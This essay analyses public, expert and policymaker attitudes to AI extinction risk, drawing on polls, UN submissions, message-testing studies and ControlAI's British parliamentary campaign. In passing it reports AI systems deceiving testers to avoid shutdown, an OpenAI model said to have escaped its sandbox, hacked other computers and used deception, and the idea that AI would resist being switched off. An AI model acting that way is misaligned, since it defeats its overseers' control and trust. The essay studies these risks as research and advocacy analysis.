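How concerned people say they are about extinction may not reflect how likely they think it is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may say "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, while someone who thinks it more likely may have decided that worrying is pointless. It is also easy to tell a pollster you are concerned. One of Habryka's allies in the 2022 thread said it is easy to persuade many people that aliens regularly visit Earth, and suspected that people who agree about AI often don't expect anything to happen.

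Jain's poll comes closest to testing that suspicion. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about 2% both expected extinction and named it. The other 4% who named AI did not think extinction likely, which suggests that most voters who make AI a political priority have some other reason, such as jobs.

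General unease about AI has been steadier than fear of extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as three years earlier. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs has risen from 64% to 71% over the past two years. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

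So the claim that nobody else cares about extinction is wrong, since polls find concern among Americans, though few treat it as a priority. The claim has some support as a description of daily life, because people can think extinction likely and never bring it up. An advocate who judged public opinion by what people mention unprompted would miss most of the concern that polls find.

### What organisations tell the United Nations

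Charbel looked for the same silence among organisations. CeSIA searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance, for exact words. "Cyber" appeared in 518, while 32 mentioned biological risk, 15 contained "superintelligence", and one contained "takeover". Charbel concluded that fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk, although these organisations had cared enough about AI governance to write in.

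A reader pointed out that a submission can discuss losing control of AI without using any of those words. The reader had Anthropic's model Claude check every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something close to it. The African Union warned that an AI might deceive its testers to avoid being shut down. South Korea's AI Safety Institute wrote that some risks may pass a tipping point after which regulation comes too late. The G20 Interfaith Forum called human disempowerment "extremely likely" on the present course. The 108 also included MIRI, a rationalist institute in Berkeley, but many of the others would not expect to be grouped with it.

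Charbel replied that losing control of AI is not the same as extinction. Charbel used another Claude model to recheck 64 submissions that CeSIA's software had flagged as discussing AI that pursues its own goals. About nine described extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence, or 0.6% of all submissions. This second check covered fewer submissions than the reader had identified, so it may have missed a few, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that explicit talk of existential risk was rare. Concern about control was about ten times as common.

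Neither number shows how many of the organisations were privately worried, because an organisation can take a risk seriously and still leave it out of its public texts. Charbel describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for "red lines", or limits that AI must never cross. Many of the people involved took catastrophic risk seriously in private. The text they agreed on named no risks, not even cyberattacks, because they feared that officials would stop reading at the first one they disputed. CeSIA spent two weeks trying to get the risks named and then sent its own submission.

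### How many people work on it

Charbel estimates that AI safety governance has roughly 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people worldwide. The essay's figures for the United States come from Green-Lowe of CAIP, a Washington advocacy group, who estimated in 2025 that there were the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Both Charbel and Green-Lowe want more money to go to advocacy, which gives them a reason to show how little advocacy there is, but the field does seem small.

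It looks especially small beside the climate movement. By 2025 the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organisations as observers. But as Charbel concedes, that total includes industry associations and groups of every kind, while the 45 organisations all specialise in AI safety. A similarly broad count for AI would start with everyone who wrote to the Global Dialogue.

Counts of AI safety researchers depend heavily on whom the counter regards as a colleague. A university researcher who studies why models fail under unfamiliar conditions is working on one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but may never have called it safety research. An AI ethics researcher who designs outside audits of AI companies does not count toward Charbel's 500, although the 2023 pause letter called for such audits. A commenter under Grace's essay thought that academics linked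 to the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, had probably made about as much progress on alignment as the alignment researchers had, "without even trying to". If that is even partly true, a count of people who identify with AI safety leaves out some of the people making progress on alignment.

A narrow count is still useful for some purposes. A minister who wants to understand how an AI might evade human control needs to meet someone who can explain it, not a specialist in biased lending software. Charbel thinks perhaps five people in France regularly meet policymakers and journalists to make that case, which is a serious shortage for a funder deciding where to send the next grant. But this doesn't show that nobody else is doing useful work, and anyone who counts only members of the network will always find that the network does nearly all the work.

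### Whether outsiders have been told

Charbel estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. At least a third of those Charbel had met at international forums did not know that serious people considered the risk a big problem. These are impressions from two years of meetings, and Charbel warns that CeSIA exists to hold such meetings. Records of who meets the European Commission make the estimate more plausible. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with an academic.

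The US Congress is further along. By mid-2026 about 40 members, or 7%, had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. In early 2023 only a handful had. Advocates' briefings may explain part of the increase.

Many people who build AI do not know the argument either. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Field asked how well they knew several terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

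One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Many arguments for extinction risk depend on it. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it.) Scalable oversight, or checking an advanced AI's work, was new or nearly new to 58%. Far more knew about the alignment problem in general, but a third knew no more than its name.

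Field suspects that scepticism comes more from this unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Only 15% of people who knew about scalable oversight agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But the link between familiarity and overall concern is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were also far more worried than everyone else. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

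Many of the experts had reached the conclusion without knowing the term. Just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought those risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Some of the 77% must also have given one of the last two answers. They may think catastrophe is worth researching but find the loudest warnings exaggerated, and someone could hold that view after hearing the full argument. The response rate was about 10%, so the survey may also have attracted people who were already interested in safety.

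Field then tested whether warnings change experts' views. Each expert read one of four short texts, which included a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The experts' agreement with the statements hardly changed, and Field could not show that the warnings had any effect.

Wilson got a more encouraging result from 100 members of the public, 79% of whom said they were more concerned after reading a text on AI risk for about three minutes. The pilot had no control group, Wilson asked people how their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after, and the first 20 participants were friends and family. Still, it suggests that the public is easier to persuade than the experts, who had presumably already thought about AI for years.

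A policymaker may also have heard the argument and rejected it. Charbel cites Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who attended the 2026 AI summit in Delhi and concluded that global policymakers knew about AGI and dismissed it. He said that talking about very powerful AI in those circles was impolite and slightly discrediting, because people saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Charbel replies that Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report, and that officials who distrust American companies might listen to advocates from elsewhere. Even so, Ball's experience is evidence against the view that policymakers only need a first conversation.

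### Whether outsiders would act badly

Gain-of-function research was Wentworth's strongest example because its danger is easy to explain. Another commenter said that governments were still funding the research just after a pandemic, even though it had no powerful defenders the commenter knew of. The commenter could not see why governments would stop something as profitable as AI if they would not stop this research.

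Someone else in the thread pointed to US restrictions on selling China the chips used to train AI. The restrictions were costly and unprecedented, and virus research had faced nothing comparable. They show that a government can act forcefully on AI. But the likely motives were national security and competition, which could also lead a government to build dangerous systems faster than its rivals.

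Charbel's more recent examples are also mixed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory tests of frontier AI systems for loss of control and scheming, with penalties, while Hawley's own party held the White House and was pushing against such regulation. At the last G7 meeting before Charbel wrote, child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda, and the ministers left loss of control out of their declaration. That was a poor result for extinction-risk advocates, but nobody at the meeting made the danger worse.

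Ordinary people's preferences are closer to those of AI safety advocates than Habryka's doubts suggest. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. When respondents chose among four views on what US companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. These respondents seldom vote on the issue, and their answers do not show what a frightened public would demand in a crisis.

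OpenAI remains the best evidence that persuading people can backfire, but it involved a few wealthy founders who had the means to start a laboratory. Legislators and voters can't do that, so the danger of telling them is different, perhaps a rushed law or a national race. The commenter who brought up OpenAI gave no example of either. The commenter's other case was a pair of US government reports from 2016 and 2017, in which officials described AI as possibly the end of life on Earth and possibly about as important as mobile phones. That looks more like a failure to take in what they had written than a harmful decision.

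### How low trust can sustain itself

Critch's complaint suggests that doubt about outsiders produces its own evidence. If a researcher suspects that officials would misunderstand the danger or respond badly, arranging meetings with them seems like a poor use of time, especially when the researcher's colleagues and funders give more credit for a clever paper. Charbel complains that there is "no h-index for minds changed", referring to the score academics use to measure how often other researchers cite them.

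Researchers who doubt that officials care about extinction or can help prevent it are tempted not to mention it when they meet one. Charbel found that nearly all the think tanks whose staff talked freely about existential risk in private obscured it in public. CeSIA had also obscured it, removing the page about risks from its website after someone advised that this would make it look more institutional.

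The official then hears about cybersecurity and transparency, and talks about those topics in reply. An official who has privately worried about losing control of AI, as many Americans have, gets no sign that it is respectable to mention this to an expert, so neither of them brings it up. The researcher has now had one more meeting in which an outsider showed no interest in extinction, and has even less reason to raise it next time.

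Someone who works, lives and socialises with other members of the network hears about extinction constantly from them and almost never from anyone else, which strengthens the impression that outsiders do not care. That impression could be misleading, since a quarter of American voters in the polls think extinction likely but do not treat AI as a leading issue. In Critch's account, the loop also affects the network's plans, because a group that expects no help from governments will find it easier to justify acting alone.

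Each step has some support, but nobody has followed the same people through all of them. Most of the evidence comes from Critch and Charbel, who both already wanted more contact with outsiders when they described the problem.

### Evidence against the loop

The network has opened in some ways, which suggests that the loop is not strong. In 2022 a LessWrong post urged more people to leave technical research and try to buy time, partly by persuading others. According to Charbel, readers decided that most people would do outreach badly and that it would backfire. Despite this distrust, MIRI has since turned its whole strategy towards communication, and field leaders surveyed at a February 2026 summit named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities.

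Talking to outsiders can also fail to reveal any shared concern. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI hacking, Charbel found ministers' staff more willing to discuss cyberattacks, but the conversation usually stopped there, and some asked whether it was all hype. Charbel admits to still holding back somewhat about existential risk, so these meetings are a weak test of how officials respond to a plain warning. But if advocates who openly warn of extinction get the same response, then officials really are indifferent or unconvinced, and the researchers who expected this were right.

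Habryka's objection goes further, because he denied that the community had trusted outsiders too little. He expected it to keep overestimating "the sanity and integrity of most of the world", and to suffer for it as it had with OpenAI and with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. He believed that OpenAI's alignment team had done some of the worst damage of any team there, because it developed the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made ChatGPT a commercial success. Governments' conduct during the pandemic had also lowered his hopes. On this account, the community's distrust came from bad experiences with outsiders, and more contact would lead to more of them. Habryka called the community's relations with the rest of the world "probably quite bad", but thought that simply trusting other people more would make things worse.

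Habryka's two main examples are not very good examples of outsiders. He described Bankman-Fried as a very prominent member of the community, and OpenAI's alignment team was working on the problem the community cared about most. Another commenter drew the opposite lesson from FTX, arguing that effective altruists and rationalists had trusted people too readily because they belonged to the same tribe, and had failed for years to notice the questionable character of several early members. The community did not seem much more honest than anyone else to this commenter, who had become more willing to work with outsiders than eight years before.

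## How the public responds to warnings of extinction

People who hear a warning that AI could kill everyone may come to think extinction more likely, worry about it more, rank it higher among their concerns, or become more willing to act, such as by signing a petition. These responses often don't occur together. A smoker can be certain that cigarettes kill, and worry about it every night, without trying to stop. In Jain's poll, many American voters thought AI extinction likely but did not make AI a political priority.

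AI ranks low among the extinction risks that people name unprompted. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people in the UK to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, ahead of nuclear and similar weapons (42%) and pandemics (37%).

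The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public awareness of AI risk, found much the same when it asked about important problems in general. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes its survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people put AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

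### A British trial of willingness to act

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, proposed experiments to find out which AI harms lead people to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, it described a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and participation in campaigns. Each experiment would have eight conditions, covering harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The lab planned to record both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

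The lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, and preregistered its plan before collecting the data. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder, describes the results. Participants read about AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

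A score of 100 marks the harm that did best, and the other harms are scored relative to it. It does not mean that everyone was ready to march against data centres. The post does not give raw differences or define zero. Zero could be a comparison group that read about no AI harm. It cannot be the harm that did worst, because extinction came last and scored 14.

Suppose that it is, and that this group's average willingness to act was 50 on a 100-point scale. If reading about environmental harms raised the average to 54, a score of 14 for extinction would mean an average of about 50.6. If environmental harms raised it to 80, the same score would mean about 54. The index would be identical in both cases, but a campaign that switched from the worst topic to the best would gain about three and a half points in the first case and almost 26 in the second.

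Research on climate messages makes the smaller gain more plausible. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 people. Six significantly changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points.

The petition result is valuable because it records what people did, but a total for the whole trial does not show which harm led them to sign. If the lab kept to eight equal groups, each had about 430 people, and the signing rates of two groups would have to differ by about six percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

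The lab's founder also worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Preregistration makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but the researchers still chose what participants read about each harm. A simpler explanation for the result is that the British already worry about the climate, so a text about AI's use of energy and water draws on an existing concern. Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa found in an online experiment that negative messages about AI's environmental impact increased support for regulation.

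According to the LessWrong post, anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and on harms to others, especially those they felt responsible for. This doesn't show that making people angrier would make them act, since people already inclined to protest may also have been quicker to anger. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, a much larger study, gives another reason for caution. It covers almost 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 online petitions. Outrage was associated with wider sharing but not with more signatures.

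### An American test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and three colleagues ran their own test in the United States in October 2025. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, so all four have a professional interest in how campaigns present AI. They argue that campaigns should start with everyday harms.

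A survey of 1,063 people tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four of the messages at random. For each question, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

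Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last with most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore overstated.

One theme has to come last in such a test, even if people find every message persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down its average. This happened to the mental health theme, which included a message in which someone praised AI as a therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often. The existential risk messages may also have suffered from their wording, although they scored below other themes in most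 groups.

In both the British and American tests, extinction was a poor topic for getting people to act, but the best topic differed. Environmental harms did best in the Social Change Lab's British test, with jobs well behind. Jobs did best in the American test by Trippenbach and colleagues, which did not include environmental harms. Still, according to Euronews (2026), seven in ten Britons surveyed by Opinium in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) were worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI.

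Focus groups described by Trippenbach and colleagues may explain why worry about AI's effect on jobs does not always lead to action. Participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a reason to act politically. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work, yet AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue.

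### Three proposed psychological barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three reasons people turn away from warnings of extinction. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death. According to terror management theory, these reminders cause anxiety, and people defend themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to what they already believe.

Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Psychologists have found it even in highly educated people who know about it. Some extinction scenarios depend on AI systems improving themselves faster and faster. A person who expects steady change will find it absurd that a useful product could become uncontrollable within months.

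The last is the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and a parent can much more easily imagine a teenager becoming dangerously attached to a chatbot.

Research in other areas of psychology supports all three effects, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. The extinction message lost in their message test, but the test doesn't show why. Respondents may have thought extinction was unlikely, or seen nothing they could do about it.

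Of the paper's explanations, the idea that people avoid reminders of death fits its evidence worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although both concern death on a huge scale. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and far exceeded searches for "AI extinction". Another of the paper's examples is *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that succeeded in moving the public. The paper's explanation for this exception is that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. That is a good argument for the self-reference effect, but if reminders of death drove audiences away, those memories should have made the film harder to accept.

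Exponential growth bias could explain why people doubt that a catastrophe will come soon, but not why so many who think one is likely still give AI a low priority.

The self-reference effect has the best support, though from experiments on other topics. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future policy or event. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because the government had cut grants for medical training. One comparison group read about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and another used the system to write about something unrelated. A second experiment, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

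Writing about their own lives made people feel closer to the problem than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. So writing about their own delayed appointment made science funding feel closer than reading about another person's cancer. But the effect on support for policies varied widely. Compared with reading the expert's story, it was 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

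These results suggest that campaigners can lower the third barrier, since people came to feel close to events they had never experienced. They also show that feeling close to a problem may hardly change what people want done about it. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that satellite security moved people more because it is less polarising. By that reasoning, it could become harder to persuade people about extinction risk as parties take sides on AI.

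The LessWrong post misreports the third barrier as people's need for a hero, a victim or someone to rescue, when extinction leaves no survivor to root for. Trippenbach and colleagues did not propose this, but other evidence gives the idea some support. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a study in which people read several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling story had an identifiable victim, harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. Real victims can also motivate campaigners. A writer from the Social Change Lab, in Waging Nonviolence (2025), recalls how activists rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him.

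### The claim that concern has collapsed

The LessWrong post also reports that the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite years of publicity and warnings about extinction.

Seismic surveyed five countries in June 2025, but a single survey cannot show a two-year fall, so the 67% must come from an earlier poll. The post's author does not identify that poll, so readers cannot check whether the question, countries and sample were the same. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic research for nearly the opposite conclusion, that concern about loss of control has held steady at around 60%. Their comparison is also weak, because it sets Seismic's survey against a British government survey from 2023.

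The claim that concern halved deserves no weight until somebody produces the earlier poll. YouGov's American polls are a better guide. They show that concern dipped and then rose again, although YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, not about loss of control.

### Audiences who became more worried

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 had a more encouraging result for extinction-risk advocates. Nate Soares, president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

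The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because 61% of people gave the same answer both times and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

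Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This fits with Field's finding that warnings had little effect on machine learning experts. It also fits with Wilson's pilot, in which 80% of readers also reported becoming more supportive of federal AI regulation. Ashkinaze and colleagues likewise found larger effects among people who knew less about the subject.

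The Harvard audience was not typical of the public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority before Soares spoke. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number after the talk, although they answered anonymously. The survey also had no question about whether people would take any action. A listener can become much more frightened and still never write to a politician, so the Harvard result does not contradict the British one.

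### Real incidents and unexpected speakers

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers a broader political range. Engagious, an American research firm, played messages to small groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in July 2026, the firm tested the argument that people should fear catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

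Between the rounds, more details emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. In August Engagious replaced the company heads in its script with this story. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed like speculation to them. Engagious also acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like science fiction, and dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. It published no scores for the two versions, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the incident.

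Engagious recommends starting with existing problems involving jobs, privacy and harm to children. It suggests moving next to the Hugging Face story, then to future catastrophe, including AI that threatens humans by itself, and finally to specific rules such as mandatory incident reports. Participants in the first round had supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for only those rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could kill them. A ban on superintelligence would mean giving up far more and has little point if the danger is imaginary, so a campaign for one probably does need to convince people of the danger.

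Clergy or retired officers might persuade conservatives better than Musk, Altman and Amodei have. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that two evangelical leaders wrote to Donald Trump in 2025 to oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute supported, surveyed national security professionals, including retired admirals and generals. Most respondents put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

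Neither the letter nor the survey was a test of whether such speakers change anyone's mind. In Brodeur's experiment on environmental messages, it made little difference whether the speaker was a scientist or a journalist. But people are used to hearing bad news about technology from both, and a pastor speaking to a congregation or a general speaking to veterans might have more influence.

### The same warning for colleagues and for a parent

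An extinction-risk advocate writing to colleagues might put the warning like this:

> Superintelligence built with current methods will probably be misaligned. Instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and a fast takeoff would leave us no time to correct mistakes. My p(doom) is 30%, so we need a pause.

The vocabulary is the easiest problem to fix. Even in plain words, the argument depends on the reader accepting that software can have goals of its own, that almost any goal would make it resist being switched off, and that AI could go from manageable to unstoppable very quickly ("a fast takeoff"). The 30% is one person's judgement, but it looks like a measurement, and a stranger has no reason to trust it. The writer also assumes that an argument is enough to persuade people before anything has happened, and that "we" includes people who can bring about a pause.

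For a parent in Britain, the advocate could write this instead:

> This year an OpenAI system escaped from its closed environment and hacked other computers. Companies are trying to build far more powerful systems. If one of those escaped and nobody could switch it off, it could kill your children and everyone else's. You can ask your MP to back a law that makes companies let outsiders test their systems before release.

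This warning describes the same danger, but a parent can see that an AI system can get out of control without first accepting a theory about goals. The warning is about their own children, and it includes something they can do. However, it doesn't explain how an AI could go from hacking computers to killing people, and a sceptical parent will ask. The advocate needs a short, concrete answer, perhaps about an AI that designs a biological virus.

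Writing the second version takes some knowledge of the reader. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults in December 2025, describes voters who lean towards the right-wing party Reform UK, rely more on traditional media and have stronger views on children's safety and national sovereignty. It suggests that policy advocates with mostly urban, online networks may not be writing for these people. Friends from LessWrong will say that the first version is clear, so an advocate who tests a draft only on them won't learn whether these voters would understand it.

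Trippenbach and colleagues would go further and campaign without mentioning extinction. They would probably start with companion chatbots, because 69% of the parents in Seismic's survey worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. They hope public anger about such harms will lead to independent audits and safety tests, which could later help prevent catastrophe too. But they admit that such a campaign might stall at "shallow interventions" such as age restrictions on chatbots. These could protect some children but would not reduce the danger from an AI system that nobody can switch off.

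## Ways of taking the warning to politicians and the public

For years, advocates who warn of extinction from AI relied mostly on private expert advice, which requires a few specialists with good contacts. Since 2024, some have tried direct briefing, in which a few paid staff write to legislators they have never met and tell them plainly that AI could kill everyone. Others want to build a broad popular coalition, which requires volunteers, voters and allies who oppose AI for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills.

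### Quiet expert influence

AI safety advocates began giving advice privately because they feared that public attention would set off a race to build superintelligence, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. So safety researchers took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, and argued for caution from there.

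Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with transparency rules in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, testing requirements in the EU's AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute, which other countries copied. Inside AI companies, researchers won a good deal of computing power for alignment work. But Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its own law. Few voters had heard of these rules, so politicians probably risked little by dropping them.

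Experts who rely on access to politicians also compete with companies that have far more of it. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies in British government disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total.

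### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded and run by Andrea Miotti, chose to approach ordinary legislators instead of ministers. Its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, comes from Gabriel Alfour, who divides the work into four steps. Staff first get people's attention, using advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails for politicians. They then explain superintelligence and the risk of extinction, because most legislators Alfour's colleagues meet have never heard of either. The third step is to persuade people to care, and the fourth is to get them to act.

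ControlAI puts almost no effort into persuading politicians. In Alfour's experience this is the easiest step, since politicians want to stay alive like everyone else. Getting them to act is much harder, because one backbencher has little power and ControlAI's staff have to work out what each one can usefully do.

In February 2026 Alfour accused the rest of AI safety of spending a decade avoiding the subject of extinction. Before the campaign started, he wrote, policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction, and some had recommended talking about current issues. He thought the community kept inventing respectable alternatives to speaking plainly, such as joining an AI company's safety team or a think tank that almost never mentioned extinction to policymakers. Alfour called this pattern "The Spectre" and believed it persisted partly because people did not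 want to alienate friends with ties to the AI companies. He considered the silence both dishonest and ineffective.

ControlAI had done some of this itself. It used to campaign on several issues, including deepfakes. In the comments on Alfour's post, Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it had misled anyone. If Habryka was right about the motive, people who campaign against deepfakes for the victims' sake would have reason to be wary of ControlAI as an ally.

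Alfour's main evidence was that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in little more than a year and that 112 supported its campaign. A critic found that 35 of these supporters were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic compared this with an early day motion from 3 February, a routine motion that MPs sign to record an opinion, which 33 MPs had signed. The critic suspected that a fair number of MPs dislike AI and will sign something against it with little prompting.

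The critic also chose five of the MPs at random and looked up what they had said about AI. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, Grok's sexualised images of women, and the climate impact of data centres.

The wording of ControlAI's statement partly supports the critic. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives have called extinction risk a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. They also say that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but do not have to support a ban.

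lgonza and the co-author are much more impressed. They rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, after comparing it with eight others. They also disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on their draft. By 5 May 2026 they counted 125 signatories, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. If half of the 93 were MPs, the campaign compares with three of the others like this:

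| Campaign | What MPs signed | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Support for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | Call for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Early day motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and far more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. It did better than Zero Hour if peers, who have less power, are also counted. But Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and the People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over a hundred staff and got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI had roughly three people working on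 its campaign, no contacts in Parliament, and a subject most MPs had never considered. Keeping pace with an established climate campaign under those conditions is an achievement, but calling ControlAI "among the fastest" overstates its speed.

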